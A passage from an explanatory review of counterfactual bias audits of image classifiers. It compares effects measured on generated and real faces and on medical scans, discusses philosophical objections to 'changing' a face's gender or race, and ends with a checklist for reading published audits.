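2. It is reversible and adds few artefacts.
3. A reliable continuous measure of the attribute exists.

Skin lightness meets all three conditions, and body width meets none. Hair length would fail at least the first, because longer hair covers the neck and shoulders, and shortening it means inventing what it hid.

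For hair, an auditor could photograph the same people with and without wigs. Denton and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested a gender classifier on hand-picked real photographs in which the same person appeared with different hair lengths and expressions. A set like this would be too small to replace the transects, but photographs of a few dozen people could show whether the effect has the same direction in real photographs.

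### Recent comparisons of generated and real images

Xu made the same skin edits to 54 faces generated with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) as to the real photographs. The next table shows how much skin tone shifted, compared with a random choice, when each model chose the best of four images. The shifts are in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use.

| Model | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
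| LAION-Aesthetics | 26.1° darker | 0.2° lighter (not significant) |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPSv2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | 0.2° darker (not significant) | 1.3° darker (not significant) |

Three shifts were significant on generated faces. On real faces, one disappeared, one became smaller and one reversed. Anyone who tested LAION-Aesthetics only on the generated faces would have reported a strong bias toward darker skin.

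Xu concludes that judging the direction and size of such a bias requires editing real images, but one generator and one attribute are limited evidence for that conclusion. The 54 generated faces also came from only three scenes and three random seeds, so they were less varied than a reader might expect from a set that size. Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL renders skin, but didn't test other generators. Still, the result is good reason for caution, because even an edit that changes only skin brightness can have different effects on generated and real faces.

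In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of audit, which compares a classifier's performance between groups instead of changing one attribute of an image. They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in real chest CT scans and tested them on generated scans of patients of different ages and sexes. They then compared the results with the classifiers' performance on 71,037 real image slices.

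The generated scans ranked seven groups in the same order as the reference on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes. The ranking from a smaller real test set of 16,761 slices had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference ranking. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the MCC estimated from the generated scans had an average error of 0.081 against the reference, compared with 0.183 for the real slices. For larger groups, the small real set did better, with an average error of 0.070, compared with 0.178 for the generated scans.

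However, the reference set overlapped with the generator's training data. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on 62,829 slices, then took the 71,037 reference slices from a combined set of those and 24,969 others, so at least 46,068 of the reference slices must have been in the training data. An auditor with few real scans of a group couldn't train a generator this way, and might get worse agreement. The study also covers only one generator and one dataset.

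Results on synthetic and real images can agree in the error rates themselves or in the difference between groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) defines "audit error" as the absolute difference between a measurement on synthetic images and the same measurement on real ones. Suppose a gender classifier's error rates for short and long hair are 12% and 8% on generated faces, but 7% and 3% on photographs. The audit error is 5 points for each group, but the difference between short and long hair is 4 points in both sets of images, and this agreement matters more for an audit of hair length.

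*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) studies whether synthetic test sets reflect performance on real data, using 12 synthetic datasets, 24 recognition models and 7 real benchmarks. A synthetic set could rank the models correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much any one of them depends on hair.

These studies don't establish a general rule about transfer. The auditor has to test it for the generator and attribute in question, because synthetic data alone can't show poor performance on real images, as *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* notes.

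### Whether an audit can change someone's gender

Some critics would object to an experiment that claims to change only a face's gender or race, even if the generator were perfect. Denton and colleagues chose not to manipulate CelebA's "Male" label, partly because celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. They worried that publishing the edits would reinforce the idea that men and women do, and should, look a certain way.

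In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a deeper objection. Causal models usually assume modularity, meaning that one can change one cause-and-effect link while leaving the others intact. For example, researchers studying university admissions might treat sex as a trait that influences which department people apply to, and then estimate the effect of sex with the department held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For instance, the category gets some of its meaning from the fact that mathematics counts as a masculine subject.

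They use religion as an example. Belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so one can't hold them fixed to find the effect of being Catholic "by itself". An individual Catholic may skip Mass, and an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed. In a modular model, it would be the same category with one altered effect.

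*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) draws on this work and concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of what categories such as race are. Applied to the transects, the objection is that there is no answer to how the classifier would treat the same face if only its gender were different.

Denton and colleagues reply that they change visible features of a face, not membership of a social group. They argue that a beard may be strongly correlated with gender but is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a man. This is a good defence of the experiment itself, because a classifier receives only pixels, and we can test how its output changes when certain pixels change without first defining gender.

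The reply limits what the result means, though. If the gender edit changes the jaw, eyebrows and makeup, the audit measures the effect of that combination of features. Another generator might change a different combination and produce a different number, and neither number would be *the* effect of gender. Xu accepts a similar limit for race, noting that changing skin lightness doesn't reproduce the differences in hair texture and facial structure that also affect how people perceive race.

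The auditor must also decide which attributes belong to the category being tested. Balakrishnan and colleagues observe that earrings may or may not be relevant to the definition of gender, depending on the culture. Suppose a feminine edit raises the classifier's error by 3 points when earrings can change and by 5 when they stay fixed. The 3-point rise is the effect of a conventionally feminine appearance, including any earrings, and the 5-point rise is the effect of that appearance apart from earrings. A statistical test can't determine which to call the effect of gender, because that depends on whether earrings count as part of gender.

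*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) offers a way to keep causal language by treating race as a high-level abstraction of lower-level attributes. It rejects the assumption that all variables must appear in one model at a single level of description. In an audit, "perceived gender" could similarly summarise a stated set of facial features. Changing perceived gender would then mean changing those features together, not switching a separate property while they stay the same. The auditor would still have to list the features and defend the choice.

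### A checklist for reading a published audit

1. **Labels.** Did people rate the edited images, or does the result depend on a labeller that may share the classifier's mistakes?
2. **Unintended changes.** Does the audit report how much every other attribute changed, and did anyone ask people an open question about what else was different?
3. **Controls.** How large is the effect compared with random directions, unedited reconstructions, or a similar edit that leaves the attribute alone?
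4. **Opposite edits.** Do adding and removing the attribute have opposite effects, or does any alteration move the score the same way?
5. **Missing images.** How many images did the auditor reject in each group, and which faces could the generator not make?
6. **Known answers.** Did the method find a bias that someone had planted in a classifier?
7. **Real images.** Does the effect have the same direction and a similar size on photographs?
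8. **Null results.** If the audit found no effect, was it precise enough to detect one that matters, and could two effects have cancelled?
9. **Wording.** Does the conclusion name the features that changed, or does it claim to have isolated gender or race?
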